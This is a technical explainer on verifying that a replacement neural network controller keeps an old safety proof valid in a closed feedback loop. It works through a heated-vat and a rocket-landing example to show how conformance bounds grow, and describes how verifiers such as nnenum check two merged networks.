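# Replacing a learned controller with an approximation: what checking the two networks together proves about the feedback loop

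## The feedback loop, the replacement and what a verifier computes

A neural network controller steers a physical system. It takes measurements of the system as input and outputs a command, such as an engine thrust or a rate of climb. Engineers usually end up retraining the controller on new data, shrinking it to fit a small computer or replacing it with a simpler network, and after each change someone has to show again that the system is safe. Verification tools, which prove statements about a network for a whole range of inputs at once, can do part of this work. For example, they can prove that the old and new networks give nearly the same output whenever they get the same input. But in operation each command changes the next measurement, so two controllers that differ slightly soon stop getting the same input.

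### A loop run by hand

Control engineers call the physical system the plant, and describe it by an equation for how its state changes. Take a vat in which a chemical reaction gives off heat. Its state is a single number x, the degrees by which the vat is above its target temperature. Left alone, the excess grows by a fifth every minute; cooling removes u degrees in the same minute. So

next x = 1.2·x − u.

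The controller reads x once every sampling period, which is one minute, and sets u to 0.5·x if x is positive and to zero otherwise. The command stays constant between readings, which engineers call a zero-order hold. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) makes the same assumption for plants that evolve in continuous time. Most machines need more frequent readings than a vat. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks from a yearly competition on controlled systems. In these, a car's cruise controller acts every 0.1 seconds, and a controller that steadies a cart on a spring acts once a second.

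If the vat starts with an excess of 10 degrees, the controller commands 5 degrees of cooling, and a minute later the excess is 12 − 5 = 7. The controller reads 7 and commands 3.5, which leaves 8.4 − 3.5 = 4.9. The third command is 2.45, which leaves 3.43. The sequence 10, 7, 4.9, 3.43 is an execution of the closed loop, which is the plant and controller together. Each command changes the state that the controller reads next.

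A safety proof has to cover every possible starting state. If the vat can start anywhere between 8 and 10 degrees, its state lies between 5.6 and 7 after one minute, between 3.92 and 4.9 after two, and between about 2.74 and 3.43 after three. Each interval is a reachable set, the set of all states that can occur at that step from the given starting states. If the vat becomes dangerous at 11 degrees, the loop is safe with a margin of one degree, because no reachable state, including the start, is above 10.

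### Replacing the controller, keeping the proof

Developers may have reason to change a controller that already has such a proof. Retraining it on new data may make it steer better, but the proof was about the old network. They may also want it to use less time and energy on the hardware that runs it, so they quantise it, which stores its weights at lower numerical precision, or prune it, which deletes some of them. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, point out that almost every verifier must start again from scratch after a change, however small, and that developers mostly make do with testing instead.

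The original can also be a table or an optimiser. ACAS Xu, a system that recommends turns to an aircraft on a collision course, began as a large table of precomputed scores, which its designers compressed into networks. A model predictive controller solves an optimisation problem at every sampling step. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) notes that this can take too long, whereas a network needs comparatively little computation and can run on embedded hardware or at a high rate. One ARCH-COMP benchmark is a network with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons that learned to steer a simple model car by imitating such an optimiser.

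Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024), in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, set out how the old proof might carry over to the new system. Suppose every state the old system can reach within k steps is at least a distance alpha from every unsafe state. Suppose also that the new system, started from the same state, is always less than alpha away from the old one at the same step. Then the new system cannot reach an unsafe state within k steps, and nobody has to compute its reachable set. For the vat, alpha is one degree. The hard part is establishing the second condition, which requires proving a limit on how far the two systems drift apart. If the proved limit is larger than alpha, the new system's safety does not follow, even if the real drift is tiny.

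People have reused proofs in other ways. The tool by Ugare and colleagues stores regions of values at an intermediate layer of the original network for which it has already proved that the output is acceptable. It adapts these regions to the changed network and stops early if the new values fall inside them. This made verification of quantised image classifiers up to 4.1 times faster, with a median speedup of 1.55, but an image classifier does not control a plant, so its output never affects its later inputs. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) deals with a controlled system whose set of unsafe states grows after deployment. Its method builds a new certificate only for the affected region and keeps the old one elsewhere. Replacing the controller is a different problem because it may change every command.

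### What makes a ReLU network hard to check

Most networks in this field are ReLU networks. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns z if it is positive and zero otherwise. The vat's controller is a ReLU network with one neuron, u = ReLU(0.5·x).

For one given input, computing the output is simple arithmetic. For a set of inputs, the analysis depends on the sign of each neuron's sum. If the sum is negative over the whole set, the neuron outputs zero, and if it is positive over the whole set, the neuron passes the sum on unchanged. If the sum can have either sign, an exact analysis has to split the set in two and follow both parts. Each such neuron can double the number of parts. The ACAS Xu networks that verification researchers use as a standard test have 300 neurons, so more than 10⁹⁰ combinations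 of signs are possible in principle. The number that occurs is usually far smaller, as Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) remark in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, though their own method, which runs through two networks at once, needs more splits than a method for one.

Verification is hard in the worst case, even for small networks. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that checking a bound on the output is coNP-hard with just one hidden layer and one output. Roughly, this means that a violation is quick to confirm once found, but no known method can quickly prove the absence of violations for every network. Checking whether two networks compute exactly the same function is quick if each has one hidden layer, but coNP-complete from two hidden layers on, according to *The Computational Complexity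 of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025). Deciding whether a feedback loop settles to its resting point is NP-hard in general, even when the network in the loop is a single neuron.

To avoid cutting at zero, tools usually compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the whole reachable set and possibly more. Take a neuron whose sum z lies between −1 and 3. A tool can enclose the graph of the ReLU between two parallel lines, 0.75·z and 0.75·z + 0.75. Every true output lies between them, but so do some values that the neuron can never produce, such as −0.5 at z = −1. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) gives the general slope as m/(m − l) for a sum between a negative number l and a positive number m. If the over-approximation contains nothing unsafe, the network is safe. If it does contain something unsafe, that may be a point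 the network can never produce, and the tool has to cut the input set or the neuron after all and repeat the check on the pieces.

### Sound, complete, and the answer "unknown"

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it reports as proved holds, and complete if it proves every property that holds. A verifier that only over-approximates is sound but incomplete. One that keeps splitting the problem until no neuron's state is uncertain is complete if given enough time, but in practice it often reaches a time limit first. Tools therefore report a property as proved, violated or unknown. A "violated" result should come with a counterexample, a concrete input on which the property fails, which anyone can check by running the network once.

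*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the yearly competition for network verifiers, in which a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. Two of the competing tools appear repeatedly in work on replaced controllers: nnenum, which splits sets at neurons, and alpha-beta-CROWN, which uses linear bounds. In the main track of 3,373 problems, the organisers counted 58 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for nnenum and one for alpha-beta-CROWN. The count combines wrong proofs with badly documented violations, so it does not measure unsoundness alone, but it is a reason to treat "sound" as a claim about the algorithm, which the program may not satisfy.

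Rounding creates another gap, because the proofs concern exact numbers and computers round. In ordinary double precision, for example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as zero instead of 1. The 2026 competition therefore tightened its rules. A counterexample's input must now meet the stated conditions exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. Rounding matters little for a controller that satisfies the property by a wide margin, but when the margin is very small, the verdict may depend on the order in which a processor adds numbers.

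### One run of the network, or many

Every VNN-COMP query is open-loop, meaning it concerns whether the outputs of a single network run satisfy some condition for all inputs in a given set. A few of the networks include a model of the plant, but the tool still checks a single pass from input to output. A closed-loop query covers many runs with the plant in between. For example, checking whether the cruise controller keeps its distance for five seconds involves 50 runs at ten commands a second. The difference is reflected in participation, with 13 tools entering VNN-COMP in 2026 and four entering Sasaki and colleagues' closed-loop category, which had 12 benchmarks.

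Closed-loop tools commonly work step by step. They enclose the network's possible commands, then the plant's possible next states, and repeat from there. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) does this with boxes, which are ranges for each state variable. The result is a sound over-approximation for any number of steps, but it can be too loose to be useful, as the vat shows. From a start between 8 and 10, the cooling is between 4 and 5 degrees and the uncooled excess is between 9.6 and 12. A crude tool that combines these ranges freely puts the next state between 4.6 and 8, while the true range is 5.6 to 7. The computed range is too wide because it includes a hot vat with weak cooling, which cannot happen because the controller cools a hotter vat harder. The extra width carries over into the next step. After three minutes the computed range runs from −1.83 to 8,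 and after five its upper end is 11.52, past the danger line, although the real vat is by then less than 2 degrees above target. The tool would have to return "unknown" for a safe loop.

A better method tracks how the command depends on the state. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combines plant and controller into one function from the current state to the next and computes bounds on that function. For the vat, the combined function is 0.7·x as long as x is positive, and the surplus disappears. With several state variables, nonlinear dynamics and many undecided neurons, some surplus always remains and can build up over the steps.

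### Equal inputs, and why they do not last

The standard way to state that two networks are close is epsilon-equivalence, which means that their outputs differ by at most epsilon for every input in a given set. It is an open-loop property, and Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues showed that deciding whether it holds is coNP-complete. The competition's standard language for stating properties could not express properties of two networks together until the version released in 2026.

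The vat's replacement controller is u = ReLU(0.5·x − 0.1), the same neuron with a slightly different bias, as rounding might produce. The two controllers' commands differ by at most 0.1 for every x, so the networks are epsilon-equivalent with epsilon = 0.1. The vat starts at 10 degrees with either controller.

| Minute | Original: x | Original: cooling | Replacement: x | Replacement: cooling | Gap in x |
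|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 4.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 3.45 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 2.45 | 5.07 | 2.435 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 3.43 | | 3.649 | | 0.219 |

At minute 0 both networks receive 10, so the guarantee applies. At minute 1 the original receives 7 and the replacement receives 7.1. Epsilon-equivalence limits the difference between the networks' outputs when both receive 7 or both receive 7.1. It does not limit the difference between the original's output at 7 and the replacement's output at 7.1, which is the difference that now arises in the loop.

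In this example, the gap each minute is 0.7 times the last one plus 0.1, so it never exceeds a third of a degree. The old safety proof has a margin of one degree, so it also covers the replacement. But this depends on the plant and on the controller's gentle slope, and the definition of epsilon-equivalence includes neither.

Adding the same four neurons to both networks shows how much the transfer argument depends on the slope. These neurons add 2 degrees of cooling for readings from 6 to 7, and their effect tapers to zero at 5.9 and 7.1. On equal inputs the networks differ exactly as before, so epsilon is still 0.1, and the original still never exceeds 10 degrees. The first minute also goes as before. In the second, the original reads 7 and cools by 5.5, while the replacement reads 7.1 and cools by 3.45. The commands are 2.05 apart, about twenty times epsilon, and the states end up at 2.9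 and 5.07. This 2.17-degree gap exceeds the margin, so the transfer argument fails at the second step.

The feedback loop requires a limit on how much the two networks' outputs can differ when their inputs differ too. Habeeb and colleagues propose (L, epsilon)-conformance, which allows the outputs to differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs, plus epsilon. With epsilon at 0.1, L = 0.5 is enough for the plain vat controllers. With the extra neurons, L must be at least 20.5, because the cooling command climbs from 2.95 to 5 degrees between readings of 5.9 and 6.

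## Rocket landing: how a small control difference grows

In the vat example, we could see the gap between the two controllers settle by running both by hand. A safety proof needs a limit on that gap that holds from every starting state, and the limit must follow from a property that a verifier can prove about the two networks. Habeeb and colleagues derive such a limit from (L, epsilon)-conformance and test it on a simulated rocket landing. Their limit is correct and easy to compute, but on the rocket it stops being informative after about 0.04 seconds.

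### The rocket and its controllers

The rocket's state consists of its height above the ground and its speed of descent. Every 0.001 seconds the controller reads both numbers and outputs a thrust, and the state changes as follows:

next height = height − 0.001·speed

next speed = speed − 0.1·thrust

The model has no gravity, so an unpowered rocket keeps its speed. The rocket simulations start at height 60 and speed 40. From there, a steady thrust of about 0.13 would bring the rocket to rest just as it reached the ground. With no thrust, the descent takes 1,500 steps, and braking makes it longer.

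In matrix form, the plant's next state is A·x + B·u, where x is the current state (height, speed) and u is the thrust. The matrix A has rows (1, −0.001) and (0, 1), and B is the column (0, −0.1).

Habeeb and colleagues trained five networks of different sizes to land this rocket. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to raise its score. Training runs began at heights between 50 and 60 and speeds between 40 and 55, and ended when height or speed reached zero. The score included a reward of 10,000 for reaching zero height and zero speed together, and a penalty of 500 for hitting the ground while still moving or for stopping in mid-air. Since all five networks learned the same task, any of them can replace any other.

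### A limit for unequal inputs

Two controllers K₁ and K₂ are (L, epsilon)-conformant on a set of states if, for every two states x₁ and x₂ in the set,

‖K₁(x₁) − K₂(x₂)‖ ≤ L·‖x₁ − x₂‖ + epsilon.

The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of the entries, so two rockets whose heights differ by 3 and whose speeds differ by 1 are 4 apart. If x₁ and x₂ are the same state, the first term on the right is zero and the condition reduces to epsilon-equivalence. The definition also implies that neither controller's own output can change by more than L·delta + 2·epsilon between two states a distance delta apart.

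The form of the condition comes from linear controllers. Suppose the original multiplies the state by weights W₁ and adds a bias b₁, while the replacement uses W₂ and b₂. Their outputs at two different states differ by

W₁·(x₁ − x₂) + (W₁ − W₂)·x₂ + (b₁ − b₂).

The part with x₁ − x₂ is at most a constant L times the distance between the inputs. The rest remains even when the inputs agree, so it goes into epsilon. Because W₁ − W₂ multiplies the state, epsilon depends on the region as well as on the networks. If the weights for height and speed each differ by 0.01, those differences alone can contribute 1 to epsilon at height 60 and speed 40, but only 0.1 at height 6 and speed 4.

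### The bound, line by line

The proof uses ‖A‖, the most that a matrix A can stretch the difference between two states. With this way of measuring distance, ‖A‖ is the largest column sum of absolute values. The columns of the rocket's A sum to 1 and 1.001, so ‖A‖ = 1.001. For B, which has a single column, ‖B‖ = 0.1.

Let dₖ be the distance between the two systems' states after k steps, and mₖ the distance between their commands at that moment. Both systems have the same plant, so subtracting one plant equation from the other gives

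new state difference = A·(old state difference) + B·(command difference).

The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, hence

dₖ ≤ ‖A‖·dₖ₋₁ + ‖B‖·mₖ₋₁.

Conformance limits the commands: mₖ₋₁ ≤ L·dₖ₋₁ + epsilon. Substituting this gives

dₖ ≤ (‖A‖ + ‖B‖·L)·dₖ₋₁ + ‖B‖·epsilon.

The bracket is the growth factor h, and the last term, c = ‖B‖·epsilon, is the new error that enters at each step. In short, dₖ ≤ h·dₖ₋₁ + c. The systems start from the same state, so d₀ = 0, d₁ ≤ c, d₂ ≤ h·c + c, and so on:

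dₖ ≤ c·(1 + h + h² + … + hᵏ⁻¹) = c·(hᵏ − 1)/(h − 1).

If h is 1, the bound is k·c. If h is below 1, old errors shrink at every step, and the bound levels off at c/(1 − h). If h is above 1, the bound grows exponentially.

The vat example is a quick test. Its plant multiplies the state by 1.2 and subtracts the full command, so ‖A‖ = 1.2 and ‖B‖ = 1. The plain controllers have L = 0.5 and epsilon = 0.1, so h = 1.7 and c = 0.1.

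| Minute | Actual gap from a start at 10 degrees | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.219 | 0.559 |
| 4 | 0.253 | 1.050 |

The bound stays within the old safety proof's one-degree margin for three minutes and exceeds it at the fourth.

### From 3.20 to 30,000 in 90 steps

For the rocket, Habeeb and colleagues take L = 1 and epsilon = 2. This gives h = 1.001 + 0.1 = 1.101 and c = 0.2. They also compute the bound for a second plant, with both 1s in A replaced by 0.8. Its ‖A‖ is 0.801, so h = 0.901.

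| Steps | Time | Bound, rocket | Bound, second plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 s | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.01 s | 3.20 | 1.31 |
| 41 | 0.041 s | 100.3 | 1.99 |
| 100 | 0.1 s | about 30,000 | 2.02 |
| 1,500 | 1.5 s | about 10⁶³ | 2.02 |

The conformance check covers heights from 0 to 60 and speeds from 0 to 40, so no two states in this region are more than 100 apart. The bound passes 100 at step 41, with at least 1,459 steps of the descent left. From then on, it is weaker than just knowing that both rockets are still in the region.

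Habeeb's doctoral thesis, *Reasoning about Safety of Camera-Based Neural Network Controlled Systems*, which includes the rocket study, presents the work as an efficient way to transfer safety proofs between controllers. With these values, the proof for the rocket would carry over for only 18 steps, even if every state the original controller can reach were 10 units away from every unsafe state.

A smaller epsilon reduces the bound only proportionally, while h is raised to the power k. To keep the bound below 1 for 1,500 steps with L = 1, epsilon would have to be about 2·10⁻⁶³. Double-precision arithmetic cannot distinguish two thrusts near 1 that differ by even 10⁻¹⁷. Faster sampling does not help. Halving the sampling period would lower h to 1.0505, but the same descent would take twice as many steps. The growth factor over each original period would be 1.0505², or about 1.1036, slightly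 more than the current 1.101.

The second plant avoids the growth, but it no longer behaves like a rocket. Habeeb and colleagues say that they added it to study a case in which h can be less than 1. On the original plant, h exceeds 1 whatever L is, since ‖A‖ alone is 1.001. No other measure of distance can bring ‖A‖ below 1, because a speed difference between two rockets persists when neither fires. On the second plant, height and speed each lose a fifth of their value every millisecond without any thrust. A rocket at height 60 with its engine off would be at about 6.4 after a hundredth of a second, far lower than its speed could take it. This shrinkage pulls any two trajectories together and keeps h below 1 for any L below 1.99.

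### The simulated difference

Habeeb and colleagues checked how much of the predicted growth occurs in simulation. They ran pairs of their networks separately from height 60 and speed 40 and compared the states after various numbers of steps. The actual difference was always below the bound, as the theorem requires, and they describe it as considerably less. The bound was closer to the simulated differences on the second plant, where h is below 1. In their conclusion, they acknowledge the large gap on the original plant and call tighter bounds crucial for proof transfer.

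These runs start from a single state and use a few networks, so they show typical behaviour but prove nothing about other starting states. They do suggest that the trained controllers stay much closer together than conformance with L = 1 and epsilon = 2 requires.

Conformance with these values is a weak requirement. An epsilon of 2 is about fifteen times the steady thrust that would land the rocket. A controller that never fires and one that always applies a thrust of 2 are conformant with epsilon = 2 for any L. After 200 steps, the second rocket has stopped at height 56, while the first is at height 52 and still descending at 40, so the two states are 44 apart. Since some pairs with epsilon = 2 do not stay close, no better formula could prove that all of them do. Still, this pair drifts apart only linearly. After 100 steps the states are 21 apart, while the bound is 30,000, so the bound's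 exponential growth must come from something other than this drift.

### The lost sign

It comes from the proof's use of norms to handle feedback. Norms measure the size of an effect but not its direction, so a controller that corrects a deviation has the same L as one that amplifies it equally strongly.

Take a plant with next x = x + 0.1·u, an original controller u = −x and a replacement u = −x + epsilon. Both controllers counteract a deviation. The gap follows

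next gap = 0.9·gap + 0.1·epsilon,

so it starts at zero, creeps up towards epsilon and never exceeds it. For the bound, ‖A‖ = 1, ‖B‖ = 0.1 and L = 1, which gives h = 1.1 and c = 0.1·epsilon. The bound after k steps is epsilon·(1.1ᵏ − 1), or about 116 epsilon after 50 steps. In the real loop the controllers' reaction removes a tenth of the gap at each step. In the bound the same tenth is added. The vat's bound fails for the same reason, with 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7 in place of 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7.

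With the sign reversed, the controllers are u = x and u = x + epsilon. They are conformant with the same L and epsilon as before, but their gap follows next gap = 1.1·gap + 0.1·epsilon and equals the bound at every step. The theorem's bound is therefore the tightest possible for this plant if only L and epsilon are known about the controllers.

The rocket behaves in nearly the same way. If the original controller sets thrust equal to speed and the replacement adds 2, both brake harder when the rocket is faster, and after 28 steps from height 60 and speed 40 the states are 1.9 apart. If the original instead sets thrust to 40 minus the speed and the replacement sets it to 42 minus the speed, both brake harder when the rocket is slower, and after 28 steps the states are 27.1 apart. The bound is 27.3. Both pairs are conformant with L = 1 and epsilon = 2. Braking harder at low speed is undesirable,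 but conformance does not exclude controllers that do it, so the bound has to cover them.

The same loss made the crude tool's ranges for the vat too wide. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, note that such methods in effect treat the controller as an adversary and miss its beneficial interaction with the system. They instead enclose the network between linear functions of the state and combine these with the plant's derivatives before taking bounds, so opposing effects can cancel. They tested this on a platoon of vehicles with up to 200 state variables. For two controllers, the corresponding remedy is to bound the gap using the stability of the original loop, which control engineers have often already established.

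An older notion of closeness, approximate bisimulation, avoids accumulation by definition. It requires that two related states be at most epsilon apart and remain related after each step, so the trajectories never separate by more than epsilon. Habeeb and colleagues consider this too strong for neural networks, because they take it to require that inputs within epsilon of each other produce outputs within epsilon. The small example above suggests that this reading is stricter than necessary. With u = −x and u = −x + epsilon, states that are epsilon apart can produce commands 2·epsilon apart. The next states are still within epsilon, because the plant scales the commands down and the difference between them pushes the states toward each other. The requirement can therefore hold for the loop even when it fails for the networks alone, but proving it means analysing the plant and both networks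 together.

Some exponential growth is real rather than an artefact of the proof. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves this for smooth, deterministic controllers that learn only from an expert's recorded runs. Their errors in operation can exceed their errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, even when the plant and the expert's loop are both stable. The result applies when the learner does not know the plant's dynamics and the recorded runs do not cover enough of the nearby states.

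### Choosing L and epsilon

The same two networks are conformant for many combinations of L and epsilon, and a smaller L usually requires a larger epsilon. Habeeb and colleagues looked for the best combination using a small hand-built network and a copy with every weight and bias shifted up or down by 0.0001. The plant was again artificial, with ‖A‖ = 0.5 and ‖B‖ = 0.4. The smallest possible L gave the tightest bound, and in general they advise choosing both numbers as small as possible.

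On that plant, the bound levels off at 0.4·epsilon/(0.5 − 0.4·L), provided L is below 1.25. This is 4·epsilon for L = 1 and 1.33·epsilon for L = 0.5. Reducing L from 1 to 0.5 therefore lowers the long-run bound if epsilon grows by less than a factor of three.

Over a few steps, the opposite choice can be better. The vat controllers with the four extra neurons, which add a burst of cooling between 6 and 7 degrees, are conformant with L = 20.5 and epsilon = 0.1. Treating the whole burst as a constant error instead gives L = 0.5 and epsilon = 2.1.

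| Minute | Bound with L = 20.5, epsilon = 0.1 | Bound with L = 0.5, epsilon = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 2.27 | 5.67 |
| 3 | 49.4 | 11.7 |

The steep description gives the better bound for the first two minutes, and at minute two its bound is almost equal to the real gap of 2.17 degrees. From the third minute on, its growth factor of 21.7 makes its bound much worse than the other one. Since both bounds hold, one can use the smaller at each step.

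Habeeb and colleagues chose L = 1 for the rocket and call the choice arbitrary. They had computed bounds after 100 steps for several combinations of L and epsilon. L made little difference when h was below 1, but the bound tended to rise with L when h was above 1. The combinations came from a pair of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with three inputs and nine outputs, which could not steer the rocket. The calculation is still valid because the formula needs only L and epsilon, but it does not show which combinations the landing controllers allow.

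On the original plant, the bound depends heavily on L. If epsilon stayed at 2, the bound after 100 steps would fall from 30,000 at L = 1 to about 563 at L = 0.5 and 36 at L = 0.1. The last figure is not far above the 21 that the pair with constant thrusts reaches. Whether trained networks permit such a small L depends on how sharply their thrust changes with height and speed.

### Where the bound applies

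The theorem assumes a linear plant, and Habeeb and colleagues leave more complex and continuous-time dynamics to future work. The argument extends easily to a nonlinear plant in discrete time. If a unit change in the state alters the next state by at most a, and a unit change in the command alters it by at most b, then h = a + b·L and c = b·epsilon. But for a strongly nonlinear plant, a and b must hold even at the worst point in the region, which makes h even larger.

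Both systems must also start from the same state. If they start a distance d₀ apart, the bound gains an extra term hᵏ·d₀. On the rocket, an initial height difference of 0.01 would add about 0.5 to the bound after 41 steps and about 150 after 100.

Finally, both trajectories have to stay in the region where conformance holds. Habeeb and colleagues checked conformance for heights from 0 to 60 and speeds from 0 to 40 by running a verifier on a single network built from the two controllers. A rocket that starts at height 60 and speed 40 stays in that region until it lands or stops, as long as its thrust is never negative. But the training runs started at speeds between 40 and 55, so nearly all of them began outside the region. If two rockets start at speed 50, the check doesn't limit the difference between their thrusts until both have slowed to 40, and by then their states may already be some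 distance apart.

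## Rocket landing: proving that two networks are close

The growth bound requires values of L and epsilon that hold for every pair of states in the region. Testing sample pairs can only rule out values, so Habeeb and colleagues turn the problem into a question that existing verifiers can handle: whether a single network can produce a forbidden output from some input in a given box.

### Two networks in one

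They merge the two controllers into one network that takes two states as input and has two outputs. The first output, delta, is the distance between the two states. The second, gamma, is the distance between the commands the two controllers give for those states. The controllers are conformant exactly when no pair of states in the region produces gamma ≥ L·delta + epsilon. Since L and epsilon are fixed numbers, this condition is linear in the two outputs, which is the form verifiers accept.

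The merged network has to compute distances with ReLUs. For two numbers a and b,

|a − b| = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a),

because at least one of the two terms is always zero. Adding up these pairs over all entries gives the sum of absolute differences, the same distance that the growth bound uses. Ordinary straight-line distance would not work, since it involves squares and a ReLU network can only approximate those.

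The construction has four steps:

1. If one controller has fewer layers, pad it with copy layers after its last hidden layer. A copy neuron takes one value with weight 1 and bias 0. It passes that value on unchanged because the output of an earlier ReLU is never negative.
2. Place the two controllers side by side, with zero weights between them.
3. Attach difference neurons to the two input states. Their sum, delta, is ready after two layers, so a chain of copy neurons carries it to the end.
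4. Attach difference neurons to the two commands, and add them up to get gamma.

The formal definition applies a ReLU at every node, including the nodes that hold the two commands. This is correct for controllers that end in a ReLU. If a controller can output negative commands, those nodes must stay linear. Otherwise the ReLU would turn both −3 and −1 into zero, and the merged network would output a difference of zero.

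The vat's two controllers, u = ReLU(0.5·x) and u = ReLU(0.5·x − 0.1), are small enough to merge by hand. The merged network has inputs x₁ and x₂, and its first layer has four neurons:

d₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), d₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), u₁ = ReLU(0.5·x₁), u₂ = ReLU(0.5·x₂ − 0.1).

The second layer computes delta = ReLU(d₁ + d₂), e₁ = ReLU(u₁ − u₂) and e₂ = ReLU(u₂ − u₁). The output layer copies delta and computes gamma = e₁ + e₂.

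With inputs 7 and 7.1, delta is 0.1 and gamma is 3.5 − 3.45 = 0.05. For L = 0.5 and epsilon = 0.1, the limit is 0.15, so gamma is within it. With inputs 10 and 8, delta is 2 and gamma is 5 − 3.9 = 1.1, which is exactly the limit. The definition of conformance allows equality, but the verifier's query counts equality as a violation. The check would therefore fail at epsilon = 0.1 and succeed at 0.11.

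### How nnenum decides the query

Habeeb and colleagues ran nnenum on their merged networks. The tool builds on an algorithm that Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) describe in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* as running the network on sets instead of points. Each set is a star set, which consists of all points c + G·α, where c is a fixed centre, G is a matrix and α ranges over a region P bounded by linear constraints.

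This format suits ReLU networks because a layer's weights and biases change only c and G. To find the range of a neuron's sum, the algorithm solves a linear program, which is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. If the range includes both positive and negative values, the algorithm cuts the set in two by adding one constraint to P for each half. It then follows the halves separately, setting the neuron's value to zero in the negative half. Every set that reaches the output is exact, and the algorithm checks whether it intersects the forbidden region.

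Suppose the vat's two inputs both range from 8 to 10, so the starting set is a square, with L = 0.5 and epsilon = 0.11. Both controllers' sums are positive throughout the square, so the algorithm doesn't need to cut it for them. The sum x₁ − x₂ ranges from −2 to 2, so the algorithm cuts the square along its diagonal. In the half where x₁ is larger, every later sum has a fixed sign. In the other half, u₁ − u₂ can still have either sign, so the algorithm must cut that half again.

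| Part of the square | gamma | Largest value of gamma − 0.5·delta |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ at least x₂ | 0.5·delta + 0.1 | 0.1 |
| x₂ larger by at most 0.2 | 0.1 − 0.5·delta | 0.1 |
| x₂ larger by more than 0.2 | 0.5·delta − 0.1 | −0.1 |

No part reaches 0.11, so the controllers are conformant on this range.

Following every cut exactly takes too long on larger networks. According to *nnenum* (2021), the paper that presents it, the tool first tries a fast over-approximation and cuts sets at neurons only when the over-approximation fails to prove the property. One over-approximation encloses the graph of an undecided ReLU in a triangle whose upper edge joins the graph's two ends.

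On the whole square, the triangles are too loose. At x₁ = x₂ the true gamma is 0.1, but the upper edges allow 0.55 for e₁ and 0.45 for e₂, which makes gamma 1.0. So the over-approximation could prove conformance with L = 0.5 only for an epsilon above 1. After the diagonal cut, the triangles are tight enough to prove it for an epsilon of 0.11 in both halves, so the second cut is unnecessary.

Combining the two techniques is harder than this example suggests. The 2021 paper reports that applying the classic scheme directly made verification slower, because over-approximation error builds up from layer to layer. An enclosure that is too wide in one layer widens the ranges in the next, so more neurons there look undecided and need their own enclosures.

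Much of the remaining engineering goes into avoiding linear programs, which *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, 2020) found took up most of the running time. Bak's tool first encloses each set in a zonotope, a star set whose region P is a box, because the range of a neuron over a zonotope follows from a simple sum. If that range has only one sign, the neuron needs no linear program. Otherwise the tool runs the network on one input to see which sign occurs, then solves one linear program to check whether the other sign is possible. For later versions of the tool, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) lists three types of zonotope alongside the triangles, and *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) also lists single linear lower and upper bounds.

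The tool's query describes a violation, so "sat" (satisfiable) means that some pair of states breaks the conformance condition. "Unsat" means that no such pair exists and the controllers are conformant. An over-approximation alone can justify only "unsat". If L is lowered to 0.4 in the vat example, the answer is "sat", and the inputs 10 and 8 are a counterexample, where gamma is 1.1, above the limit of 0.91.

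The query gives a yes or no for one choice of L and epsilon, so finding the smallest epsilon for a given L requires repeating the query with different values of epsilon.

### The price of a pair of inputs

The rocket's controllers each have two inputs, so their merged network has four. This makes the search larger than you would expect from the number of neurons. For example, two single-input controllers might each consist of ten straight pieces. If both receive the same input, their breakpoints divide its range into at most 19 parts. If the inputs are independent, each piece of one controller can occur with each piece of the other, which gives 100 combinations before the difference neurons add more.

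Padding makes the merged network even larger. The smallest rocket controller has hidden layers of 500 and 400 neurons, and the deepest has six hidden layers with 1,600 neurons in total. Merging them requires four copies of the smaller controller's 400-neuron layer, which add 1,600 neurons and bring the total to about 4,100. The copies should never need a cut, because their values cannot be negative. But a loose enclosure can include negative values that never occur, and then the copies look undecided too.

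Teuber and colleagues considered stitching networks together in this way for epsilon-equivalence but rejected it because of the padding and the larger weight matrices. Joining two 500-by-400 matrices, for example, gives a 1,000-by-800 matrix in which half of the entries are zero. Instead, they run the input set through the first network, which splits it into parts, and then run the original inputs for each part through the second network. The two networks' outputs still correspond point by point, so the method can subtract one from the other directly. When the networks are nearly identical, however, their neurons switch at almost the same place, and the cuts produce very thin sets. Linear-programming solvers tend to be numerically unreliable on such sets.

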